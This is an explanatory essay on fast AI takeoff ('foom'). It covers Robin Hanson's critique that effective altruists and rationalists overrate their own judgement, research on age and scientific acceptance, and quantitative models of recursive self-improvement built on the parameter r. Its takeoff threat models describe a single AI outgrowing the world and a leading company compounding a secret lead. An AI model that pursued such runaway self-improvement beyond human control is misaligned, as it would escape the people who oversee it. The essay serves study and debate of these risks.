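# Confidence in a fast AI takeoff and the criticism of effective altruism's reasoning

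## Fast takeoff and the people who expect it

An artificial intelligence (AI) *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last between a few days and a few years, and a slow one a decade or more. Much of the case for expecting a fast takeoff comes from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists, whose members took up the idea when most AI experts did not share it. Critics, the economist Robin Hanson first among them, say that these communities trust their own judgement too much. The criticism concerns both AI itself and how confident anyone should be in a view that most people with relevant expertise reject or ignore.

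Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from a feedback loop. Designing AI takes intelligence, so an AI that is good at it could help design a better AI, which would be even better at designing AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the name *intelligence explosion* to the case in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. The argument depends on this acceleration. For example, if the first round took twelve months and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit within two years. If every round took twelve months, AI would keep improving by one round a year. If each round were harder than the last and took longer, progress would slow down even though machines were doing the work.

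Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use the narrower term *foom* for a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself and outgrows the rest of the world. An intelligence explosion across the whole AI industry, with a dozen companies staying roughly level, would be a fast takeoff but not a foom. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in size in a matter of months, but he doubts that one project would leave all the others behind.

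Writers disagree about how quick a takeoff must be to count as fast. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the rationalists' main forum, calls a takeoff "hard" if it takes minutes, days or months and "soft" if it takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and moderate if it takes months or years. A two-year takeoff is therefore soft on LessWrong's scale and moderate on Bostrom's, though most people living through it would surely call it fast. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would bring faster growth than any on record.

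### Timing, speed and danger

People often conflate three separate questions about very capable AI, which are when it will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether it will be dangerous. One person may expect human-level AI in five years and then several decades of gradual change, while another expects it in 2080 and vastly superhuman AI a week later. In the mid-2010s, disputes about AI risk were mostly about when human-level AI would arrive. Ten years later, many people with little fear of AI also expect it soon, and their disagreement with those who are worried is arguably about how quickly it would transform the world.

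The term "slow takeoff" makes this harder because it sounds like "AI will come late". One LessWrong post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. In a gradual takeoff, developers use moderately capable AI for AI research early on, so every stage starts with more resources than it would otherwise have had, and the end point may come sooner. In an abrupt takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

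Speed affects how dangerous an AI takeoff would be, but doesn't determine it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if takeoff is slow, people can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and involve governments, so nobody has to get everything right in advance. A sudden takeoff, or "foom", would give little warning. But the slow takeoff in that account is also chaotic, with companies and states competing and nobody able to direct events. A foom wouldn't have to end badly, either. Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s, insisted in a 2008 exchange that a single mind more powerful than every other could still be "Friendly", his word for an AI with good values. The exchange was later printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

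A forecaster can be right about one of these questions and wrong about another, so a good record on one is not automatically a reason to trust their answers to the rest. The Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), a leader reprinted from The Economist, praises effective altruists for repeatedly predicting the rapid progress of AI. That success mainly concerns timing, and someone could predict every advance up to human level and still be wrong about what happens beyond it.

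### Two movements and one debate

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then acts on the answers. Its ideas go back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

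Effective altruism's three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, according to an academic and EA proponent quoted in *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer in The Standard. The work on risk grew along with *longtermism*, the view that the interests of people not yet born should weigh heavily in what we do now. On that view, anything that could end humanity matters enormously because it would also prevent every later generation. EA has no leader and no formal membership test, but surveys give some idea of who takes part. In a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, about 69% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4.

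The rationalist community studies how to reason better by weighing evidence according to the rules of probability and noticing the errors people are prone to. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the community's formation to 2006–2009. It grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and then around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Members commonly read the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. AI was part of the community from the beginning. Yudkowsky had helped found the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, years before Overcoming Bias existed, so people who came to learn about reasoning were learning from someone who already had firm views on AI.

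The best-known argument about foom began on Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008 with a post by Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University. Over the following weeks he and Yudkowsky answered each other in dozens of posts, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to LessWrong's history of the debate, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to summarize and analyze it.

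In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a free e-book of more than 700 pages. It includes a transcript of the 2011 debate, Sotala's summary and a technical report of about 150 pages by Yudkowsky on the dynamics of takeoff. MIRI employed Yudkowsky, but Hanson is the sole author of 30 of the 62 chapters. Their views did not converge, and Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014.

Concern about foom reached EA largely through people and organisations that belonged to both communities. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013) reports on an Effective Altruism Summit that brought together MIRI, GiveWell, Giving What We Can and the Center for Applied Rationality, which trains people in reasoning skills. It describes the Center as in practice "deeply embedded in the effective altruism community". The concern also fitted EA's reasoning, because a movement that ranks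 causes by how much good a donation can do, and that counts future people, will give high priority to even a small chance of human extinction.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how this community produces knowledge, argues that the overlapping groups have since merged into one, held together by web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Some members needed persuading about AI. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher interviewed for AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause, but later decided he had been wrong.

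Effective altruism adopted a broad concern about AI, and the expectation of a fast takeoff was only one part of it. Christiano, whose work effective altruists read closely, has argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff will be slow. Whether someone is an effective altruist is therefore a poor guide to how fast they expect takeoff to be.

As of 2026, AI safety is a field of its own, and government funding for it overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. EA is growing again after the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the face of the movement. The Trump administration now openly attacks EA. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety gets more emphasis than any other cause, but that global health and development still gets much more money.

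### Two ways to doubt a belief

Belief in foom was *contrarian* in 2008, meaning that most people with relevant expertise did not hold it. That did not make the belief false, since experts have been wrong before, but it does affect the belief's *epistemic status*, which is how well supported it is and therefore how much confidence in it is reasonable.

People can lose confidence in a conclusion because they get new evidence about the question or because they learn that their reasoning may be unreliable. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. A scan that contradicted his diagnosis would be evidence about the patient. His lack of sleep is instead evidence about how reliable his reasoning is, which philosophers call *higher-order evidence*. It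 doesn't change the symptoms, but tired people misread symptoms, so he lowers his confidence until he has checked his thinking again.

Disputes about takeoff involve both object-level arguments and higher-order evidence. An *object-level argument* is about AI itself, such as whether each round of improvement would speed up the next. Higher-order evidence includes facts about the believers, such as whether they are young, mostly hear from one another, or have a good forecasting record. This evidence can lower confidence in their view or, as with a good forecasting record, raise it.

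As higher-order evidence, the resident's tiredness casts doubt on his diagnosis without favouring a rival one, and it would have cast the same doubt on anything else he concluded that night. Similarly, a flaw in how effective altruists form their opinions would be a reason for them to be less sure of a fast takeoff, but it would not be evidence that takeoff will be slow. They would have the same reason for doubt if they had all expected a slow takeoff. The doubt also applies only to the people whose reasoning is in question. A well-rested colleague who reads the same chart and also finds an embolism has no reason to worry about the resident's tiredness, and an outsider who worked out the case for a fast takeoff independently would be in a similar position.

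Philosophers dispute how much any of this should count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out. Some hold that confidence should follow the evidence on the question itself, because a doctor's lack of sleep has no bearing on a patient's condition. Others, including Christensen, think a nurse's warning about the lack of sleep should change what the doctor believes, and it does seem reckless to prescribe as though the nurse had said nothing. The doctor can sleep and look at the chart again in the morning, or order a scan. A takeoff forecast is harder to check, because the decisive test is the event itself, and until then much of the rechecking falls to the people whose reliability is in question.

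Both kinds of reason already appeared in the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement", that sit among others on brains, economic growth and manufacturing. In 2015 Hanson wrote about the believers themselves and called effective altruism a youth movement.

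## The charge that effective altruism is a youth movement

Hanson wrote that 2015 post after speaking at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, and talking with people there for a few days. He opened by joking about "effective cars", a supposedly revolutionary movement of philosophy students who think that people should drive cars to work instead of growing plants in them. He thought a call for evidence and careful reasoning couldn't be what set effective altruists apart, since nobody is against doing charity well. He decided that they were really united by an attitude common among young groups in any period, that older people have run things badly and a new generation should take over.

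Hanson used AI as his example of where this attitude leads. He didn't number his points or spell out a conclusion, but the argument comes to something like this:

1. The worry about foom rests on neither formal statistics nor theories that experts agree on.
2. The community "just trusts its own judgment" about which reasoning is careful, and does not worry much if outsiders disagree.
3. Youth movements typically exaggerate how badly their elders have done and how much better they will do themselves.
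4. Effective altruism is a youth movement, so it is probably more confident about foom than its reasons justify.

Hanson simply asserted that foom had no statistics or consensus theory behind it. He was well placed to know, since he had debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years and would have come across any such evidence. Researchers have published a good deal on takeoff since 2015, so his claim may no longer be true.

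Hanson based his claim about the community's judgement on knowing its members personally. He described rationalists taking classes in how to be rational, discussing it at length, and then deciding that they were rational enough to embrace "many quite contrarian conclusions". He gave no example of them ignoring a good objection from outside, and MIRI had printed his own side of the foom debate at great length. But Hanson had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and it is easier to argue with a familiar critic than to take seriously a whole profession that isn't interested.

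He offered more support for the claim about exaggeration, including a disagreement between two talks at the conference. MacAskill said that the effectiveness of charities follows something like a thick-tailed power law, in which a few options do many times more good than the typical one. This matters to effective altruists because a long search for the best charity is only worthwhile if that charity does much more good than the rest. MacAskill showed no data, but the economist Eva Vivalt did, and her estimates were close to a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which most options are near the average and extreme ones are rare.

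Hanson later added a correction, provisionally accepting Brienne Yudkowsky's summary of Vivalt's findings. According to this summary, Vivalt could hardly distinguish between different ways of achieving the same effect, and her data did not cover differences between kinds of aim. For example, ten programmes to improve school attendance might all work about equally well, while malaria prevention did far more good per pound than any of them. MacAskill and Vivalt could then both be right. The correction left the post without any data to support its argument, and data about charities would have shown very little about AI anyway.

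Hanson was hopeful about effective altruism's future. Youth movements create strong bonds within a generation, he wrote, and as members get older they gain skills and real influence, moderate their positions and learn to compromise. The sixties counterculture had done this, and the libertarians had done it a bit later. He also welcomed charity evaluators such as GiveWell, because most industries have room for independent judges of quality. He had presented the youth movement account on the last slide of his talk, and he reported that none of the many people who spoke to him about the talk afterwards disagreed with that account.

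### Careers, vocabulary and older people

Hanson later explained what young people might get out of such a movement. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published a long interview with him, *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. The interview was mainly about *The Elephant in the Brain*, his book with Kevin Simler about the self-interested motives that people hide even from themselves.

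Young people who join an established profession have to work for decades to reach the positions older people hold. If they can set aside the existing hierarchy and build a new one, they can start near the top. Hanson's example was cryptocurrency, which let people skip the slow climb through the finance industry. The founders of a new hierarchy have a reason to keep older people out, since more experienced recruits would take the senior jobs. Hanson compared them to sailors who have sunk a rival's boat and won't let the swimmers climb aboard their own.

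Hanson thought a group could also exclude people less directly, when its members talk mostly to each other, assume that earlier discussions are irrelevant and make up new terms for everything. He found this suspicious, and thought it plausible that they do it precisely to stop people used to the old ways from joining in.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, was director of research at 80,000 Hours. He agreed that effective altruists were young and criticised their elders, and asked whether anything was wrong with that. He doubted that they cut themselves off very much. He said many respected the movements they had grown out of and saw themselves as the next step in a long effort to measure what works, like evidence-based policy. Hanson replied that youth movements can do a lot of good, because institutions get stuck and it may take a whole group acting together to move them. But he said their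 members should admit that they won't achieve much in the early years. Their influence comes decades later, when they hold senior positions and still have strong ties to one another.

Neither man offered much evidence about exclusion or private vocabulary. "Foom" is private vocabulary, although Hanson uses it too. The career incentive is plausible, and it helps explain why people in their twenties start new organisations. But it would be just as strong in a young movement that expected AI to progress slowly, so it does little to explain why some of them came to expect a fast takeoff.

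Older experts also have a stake, since someone who has spent thirty years in a field stands to lose if newcomers persuade funders that its priorities are wrong. Hanson applies his theory of hidden motives to everybody, including, as Wiblin and Harris report, critics of effective altruism. He suspected that some of them resent people who seem to think themselves morally superior, and that they give other reasons for their criticism because they do not want to admit this.

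Later in the interview, Hanson made an argument that bears more directly on foom. He said the people he and Wiblin both knew stood out for their "taste for abstraction". He thought abstraction comes more easily early in life and detail later, so a field full of young people will neglect the details. He connected this with construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things in broad categories and nearby things in detail. When people think about the far future, they use too few categories, expect everything within a category to behave alike and become overconfident about how well their theories apply.

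The argument for foom is open to this criticism. It goes from a general claim about intelligence to a forecast about machines, and in its simplest form it leaves out most of what slows research in practice, such as waiting for experiments to finish and finding that a promising idea doesn't work. Hanson complained that people discussing AI risk spend little time on the facts before turning to which futures they would prefer. If he was right, this is a real fault, but people of any age can correct it by working out the details.

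Wiblin himself raised another difficulty when he suggested that strident contrarianism is more common among young people because they need to make a name for themselves, and one way to do so is to say things that are "interesting and wrong". Hanson agreed that they have to stand out. Such an incentive could plausibly favour foom over duller forecasts, and unlike the career incentive, it affects what people believe.

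### Whether youth movements exaggerate

Hanson's examples of exaggeration are easy to recognise. The 1960s counterculture thought it was the first generation to discover sex, emotional authenticity and a concern for community, and many young revolutionaries have believed that nobody before them really cared about inequality. But he didn't count cases, and people remember the embarrassing ones. To show that youth makes a difference, he would also need to look at movements of older people. Political parties led by people in their sixties also exaggerate a great deal.

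It also matters what these groups were exaggerating. A student in 1968 who wrongly believed that his generation was the first to care about inequality may still have been right about inequality. Effective altruists could likewise be conceited about their originality and still be right about malaria nets or AI. But exaggerating their own competence would undermine their view of foom, because if they overrate their reasoning, they will put too much trust in any conclusion that depends mainly on it.

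Hanson clearly suspected that they did. His main evidence was that they had embraced contrarian conclusions, but this will persuade only someone who already thinks those conclusions are badly supported.

Some people sympathetic to effective altruism have described a more specific mistake that young people can make. Experts often rely on background knowledge that takes years to acquire, so an argument that is clear to their colleagues may sound vague or incoherent to a newcomer. A newcomer who accepts only explicit, easily followed arguments will then reject some good ones. The expert gets exasperated and appeals to authority, which the newcomer takes as proof that there was no argument. People with this habit could sincerely believe that they had looked for sound objections to foom and found none. The habit comes from inexperience in a subject, though, so a sixty-year-old physicist new to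 economics may well do the same.

Hanson himself credited the young with some advantages. Older people have experience, knowledge of particular tasks and "crystallized" intelligence, the knowledge and skill people build up over a lifetime. Young people have more "fluid" intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and come to a question with fewer preconceptions. Judging the case for a fast takeoff surely requires the strengths of both groups, because nobody has lived through a takeoff, but many people know from experience how long it takes to turn a discovery into something that works.

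### How young effective altruists are

Hanson was right about the ages. In 2015 the median respondent to the regular survey of effective altruists was 26. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reported that 82% of respondents were 34 or younger, and half had become involved by the age of 24.

Effective altruists have been getting older. The median age of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey was 31, up from 25 in 2014. The median would have risen by ten years if the same people had stayed and nobody had joined. It rose by six, so younger people were still joining. The average age at joining also rose, from around 25 in the early cohorts to around 28 in recent ones. The movement therefore doesn't seem to be shutting out older people, although its newcomers are still fairly young. By 2024 more than half of respondents had full-time jobs and fewer than a quarter were students.

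These figures are rough because nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, and less involved people are probably less likely to answer. The number of respondents also fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, so some of the recent rise in age may reflect who stopped answering. Hanson's remark about youth was about the people who worked and had influence in these groups. The average age of all members is weak evidence about them, since a movement with a median age of 31 could take its opinions about AI from people in their fifties.

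Effective altruism's members have aged, which allows a crude test of Hanson's expectation that they would moderate their positions as they matured. If concern about AI were mainly a product of youth, it would probably have faded, but AI has become a bigger part of the movement. However, members who changed their minds may have left, and people can worry about AI without expecting a fast takeoff.

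### Age and the acceptance of new ideas

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this claim, known as Planck's principle, is correct, rejection by senior experts is weaker evidence against an idea than it seems, and enthusiasm among the young may be an early sign that the idea is true.

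In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues tested the principle on the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. Among the scientists who accepted the theory by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so, but the small minority who still held out after that were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes a study that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, and slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory.

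Peter Messeri found, more surprisingly, that senior geologists tended to be the first to work on the assumption that continents move, which most of their profession rejected until the mid-1960s. Among the 96 North American earth scientists he studied, those who had adopted the assumption by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. In 1964 the gap was 23 years. It narrowed from 1966, once the evidence had swung opinion in favour of the theory, and then reversed. Messeri pointed to something similar in eighteenth-century chemistry, where the first converts to Lavoisier's theory of oxygen were middle-aged men with close ties to him and younger chemists followed later.

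His explanation was that supporting a disreputable theory is risky for anyone who still has a career to make, so young scientists wait until it is safe, while senior ones can risk being wrong. This suggests that early support for foom is more informative when it comes from people with something to lose. A professor of computer science who endorsed foom in 2008 would have put their reputation at risk, while a student who endorsed it on LessWrong risked much less and may have gained friends by it.

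In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They grouped papers by content into narrow subfields and compared the 3,076 in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar ones whose leading figure had not died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Much of the growth was in important work. Papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% became about 38% more common, while the number in the least-cited quarter showed no clear change.

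The newcomers worked on central questions in the subfield but drew on research from outside it. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over money or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a famous living scientist. Azoulay told MIT News that scientists who reach the top may come to dismiss ideas from elsewhere too quickly and for too long.

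This gives some support to the idea that established leaders hold new thinking back, but it isn't really a finding about age, because the main comparison was between people who had worked with the star and people who hadn't. Azoulay and colleagues write that the claim that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories has "received little empirical support", and they warn against applying their results to fields that work differently from the life sciences. At most, the study is a reason to treat the indifference of leading AI researchers in 2008 as slightly weaker evidence against foom. The outsiders it studied were publishing research in scientific journals, and most of the people worried about foom at the time were not.

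Young scientists do seem more willing to experiment with ideas. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for new terms and checked how long each author had been active in the field. They found that researchers earlier in their careers were on average more likely to try newer ideas, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. The article suggests that such researchers may deserve more consideration for grants and tenure.

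Younger scientists may try more new ideas, even though older ones accept the successful ones about as readily. But studies of how scientists received the theories of evolution, oxygen and continental drift cover only ideas that turned out to be right, or close to it. They can't show whether younger or older scientists are quicker to embrace wrong ideas, and we would want to know that before deciding whether a young movement's enthusiasm for foom is a bad sign.

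A researcher can be more adventurous without being a worse judge of ideas. Suppose a young researcher tries 30 new ideas and an older one tries ten, and they choose equally well, so that one in ten of the ideas each tries is good. On average, the young researcher will try three good ideas and 27 bad ones, and the older researcher will try one good idea and nine bad ones. The young researcher contributes more good new ideas and makes more mistakes, with the same rate of success.

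Trying thirty ideas is fine, and science probably needs people who do. But being 90% sure of every one would be a serious mistake, because in this example the right confidence is 10%. A biologist can test an idea by running an experiment, but effective altruists interested in foom had no experiment to run and still had to decide how strongly to believe in it. Youth might make people more willing to consider such an idea, which is good, but it doesn't justify confidence in it.

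### Judging a claim by its origin

Planck's principle grew out of his disappointment that his early work on thermodynamics at first went unrecognized. Rejecting the principle because Planck had a grievance would be an example of the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. A better objection is that his own case fits the principle badly. His work gained acceptance in little more than ten years, his opponent Wilhelm Ostwald was only five years older than he was, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over, was fourteen years older.

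It would be the same fallacy to dismiss a fast AI takeoff because young people believe in it. I. J. Good was 48 when he described the intelligence explosion, but the feedback loop he described would be just as likely to work if he had been 18.

Hanson didn't argue this way. He had already given his reasons for doubting foom in posts about brains and economic growth, and in 2015 he was writing about how much the believers trusted themselves. Facts about people are good evidence on that question, just as a missed night's sleep is evidence about a doctor's reliability. They matter most to someone who expects a fast takeoff only because clever people at a conference do, but they also matter to the clever people, who have to ask how likely they are to have made a mistake.

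The charge is legitimate as higher-order evidence, but youth is weak evidence of this kind. We have good reason to think that exhausted doctors make more mistakes than rested ones, but the research on scientists gives no comparable reason to think that people in their twenties are worse at judging new theories.

The most worrying part of Hanson's account would apply to a group of any age. A community that sets its own standard of careful reasoning and isn't much troubled when outsiders disagree will have trouble finding its mistakes. Youth might help explain how a group got into such habits, but once we know how it deals with criticism, knowing its members' ages adds very little. A group of 25-year-olds who ask hostile experts to attack their forecast, and then revise it, deserve more trust than a group of sixty-year-olds who never ask.

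Hanson's description of effective altruists could be checked against their habits, including how they recruit members and whether anyone outside reviews their work. In 2015 he gave his impressions and no systematic evidence. By the end of the 2018 interview, he wanted effective altruists to list what they had learned in the past five or ten years that nobody had known before, which would be more useful than a change in the movement's age profile. He said it wasn't enough to have their hearts in the right place and be talking about an important topic.

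## The argument for a fast takeoff, premise by premise

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument needs three premises:

1. AI will become able to do AI research.
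2. A better AI will do this research better, or do more of it.
3. Improvements won't become so much harder to find that the loop slows down anyway.

Good assumed the first two premises in his definition of the machine, and he said very little in support of the third. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if some part of the process can't keep up.

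Yudkowsky examined the third premise in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), the technical report that MIRI printed with the foom debate. He asked what return a mind gets when it works on improving itself and reinvests the gains. Some of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and their abilities grew enormously. Natural selection, a blind search, doesn't seem to have needed vastly more time for each further step. Yudkowsky inferred that better minds did not become steeply harder to find, at least over this range.

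This is suggestive, but the evolution of apes into humans is very different from the work of software companies. Hanson attributes much of humanity's rise to culture, which lets people build on others' discoveries. If he is right, the evolution of brains is weaker evidence about the returns to a better brain. Yudkowsky had no direct measurement of those returns, and he presented the question as an open problem for other researchers.

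### A number for the third premise

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, turns the third premise into something one can try to measure. It starts from the point at which AI can do every task that an AI company's remote research staff do, and supposes that the amount of computer hardware then stops growing. Real companies would keep buying chips, so this assumption makes an explosion less likely, but it lets the report leave out the slow work of building chip factories. Only software can still improve, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that developers build around a model.

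They explain the dynamics with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

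Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers rather than six, and that each later one takes one and a half times as many as the last. Two researchers finish three papers in six weeks, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. Taken literally, the model would fit any number of doublings into eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the one before, each takes longer than the last and progress slows.

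Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use a quantity called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work ever done on the problem). They measure efficiency by how much research the AI can do on the same hardware, so an advance that makes each AI twice as productive counts the same as one that lets twice as many AIs run.

The speed of the loop follows from *r* in two steps. One doubling of efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime. Dividing by two gives the time each doubling takes as a multiple of the one before:

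2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. The table applies the formula to ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as productive at research, on the assumption that the first doubling takes one month and *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Time per doubling, as a multiple of the last | Time for ten doublings |
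|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months |

The speed of takeoff doesn't jump at *r* = 1, the point at which progress begins to accelerate, although people who discuss the intelligence explosion tend to treat that point as decisive. At *r* = 0.7, progress slows over time, but AI still becomes about thirty times as productive within the first year. Eth and Davidson think this would be roughly comparable to current yearly progress from software and hardware together, except that it would begin with AI already able to replace AI researchers.

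The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. If it took six months instead of one, ten doublings would take about 27 years at *r* = 0.7 and about three years at *r* = 1.2. Eth and Davidson chose one month mainly as an illustration. They estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and they guess that a huge number of AI researchers could shorten this to a month or two. The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on the second premise, particularly on how many AI researchers a company could run when AI first matches its staff. Eth and Davidson expect this number to far exceed the number of leading human researchers, either immediately or soon after, but they acknowledge that the first such systems may be very expensive to run.

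The model also assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. In practice, people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Eth and Davidson expect copies of an AI to coordinate better than people do, but some of this waste would remain. It would bring every row of the table closer to the row for *r* = 1.

### Estimates of r

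AI does not yet do all the research, so estimates of *r* are based on research done by humans. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared improvements in the efficiency of image recognition software with growth in the number of people publishing on it. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

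Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. The image recognition estimate leaves out techniques that developers apply after the main training, and much of the progress that gives AI new abilities. They thought each omission might justify doubling *r*, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and their scenario assumes that computing power doesn't grow, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened to slow progress.

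The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1, and they rest on judgement, so whether the loop would accelerate depends more on them than on Epoch's data. The data also have weaknesses. Epoch measured the cost of *training* image recognition systems, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of *running* its systems. An OpenAI analysis found that the two costs fell at almost the same rate for image recognition, which makes this less of a concern. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, since the average newcomer to a fashionable field may be better or worse than the people already there.

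Cunningham and colleagues made a similar estimate with a different method. They divided the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, counting the computing power used for experiments as part of the effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so their answer is 1, which is on the boundary. But they also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5 times a year for the main training stage of the largest models to ten times a year for everything combined. If research effort still triples each year, these two figures give answers of 0.8 and 2.1.

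The two groups used different methods, and both found plausible values above and below 1. Their results don't justify 90% confidence either that the loop would accelerate or that it would fizzle. They do show that an explosion is a serious possibility, which Good and Yudkowsky could not show.

### Many small innovations

Hanson's main objection in the foom debate was that most innovation consists of small improvements by many different teams, who copy, buy and build on each other's work. He thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, so making a mind more capable means improving many of them. On this view, one project could leave everyone else behind only if it found something worth more than all that its rivals discovered in the same period. Yudkowsky believed that a few deep insights into how minds work might be worth that much.

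Hanson may well be right about innovation, but the loop doesn't need a great insight. In the toy model, each paper makes the software only slightly more efficient. Eth and Davidson state that their argument involves no sudden jumps, only ordinary improvements that feed back into research. If a thousand small improvements spread across a dozen AI companies, all the companies speed up together. Hanson's objection therefore counts against foom but has little force against a fast takeoff across the industry.

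It also needs the improvements to spread. If two companies follow the path for *r* = 1.2 in the table, with one three months behind the other, the follower won't have finished its fourth doubling when the leader finishes its tenth, and the leader's AI will be about seventy times as productive. An accelerating loop can therefore turn a modest lead into a huge one without any great insight, if the leader keeps its work secret. In practice the gap would probably be much smaller, because staff change jobs and companies publish their work or steal each other's. But how well AI companies keep secrets is a separate question from how large innovations are, and we can learn little about it from the 2008 debate.

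In 2022, Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update* and noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. He called this weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly superior. Calling it weak seems fair, because the self-improvement loop had hardly started and a lead hadn't yet had a chance to compound.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the third premise, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. His best-known example, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad sees no reason for AI to escape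 this pattern. He also thinks that sustained rapid growth in intelligence would be so extraordinary that we should demand very good evidence before expecting it.

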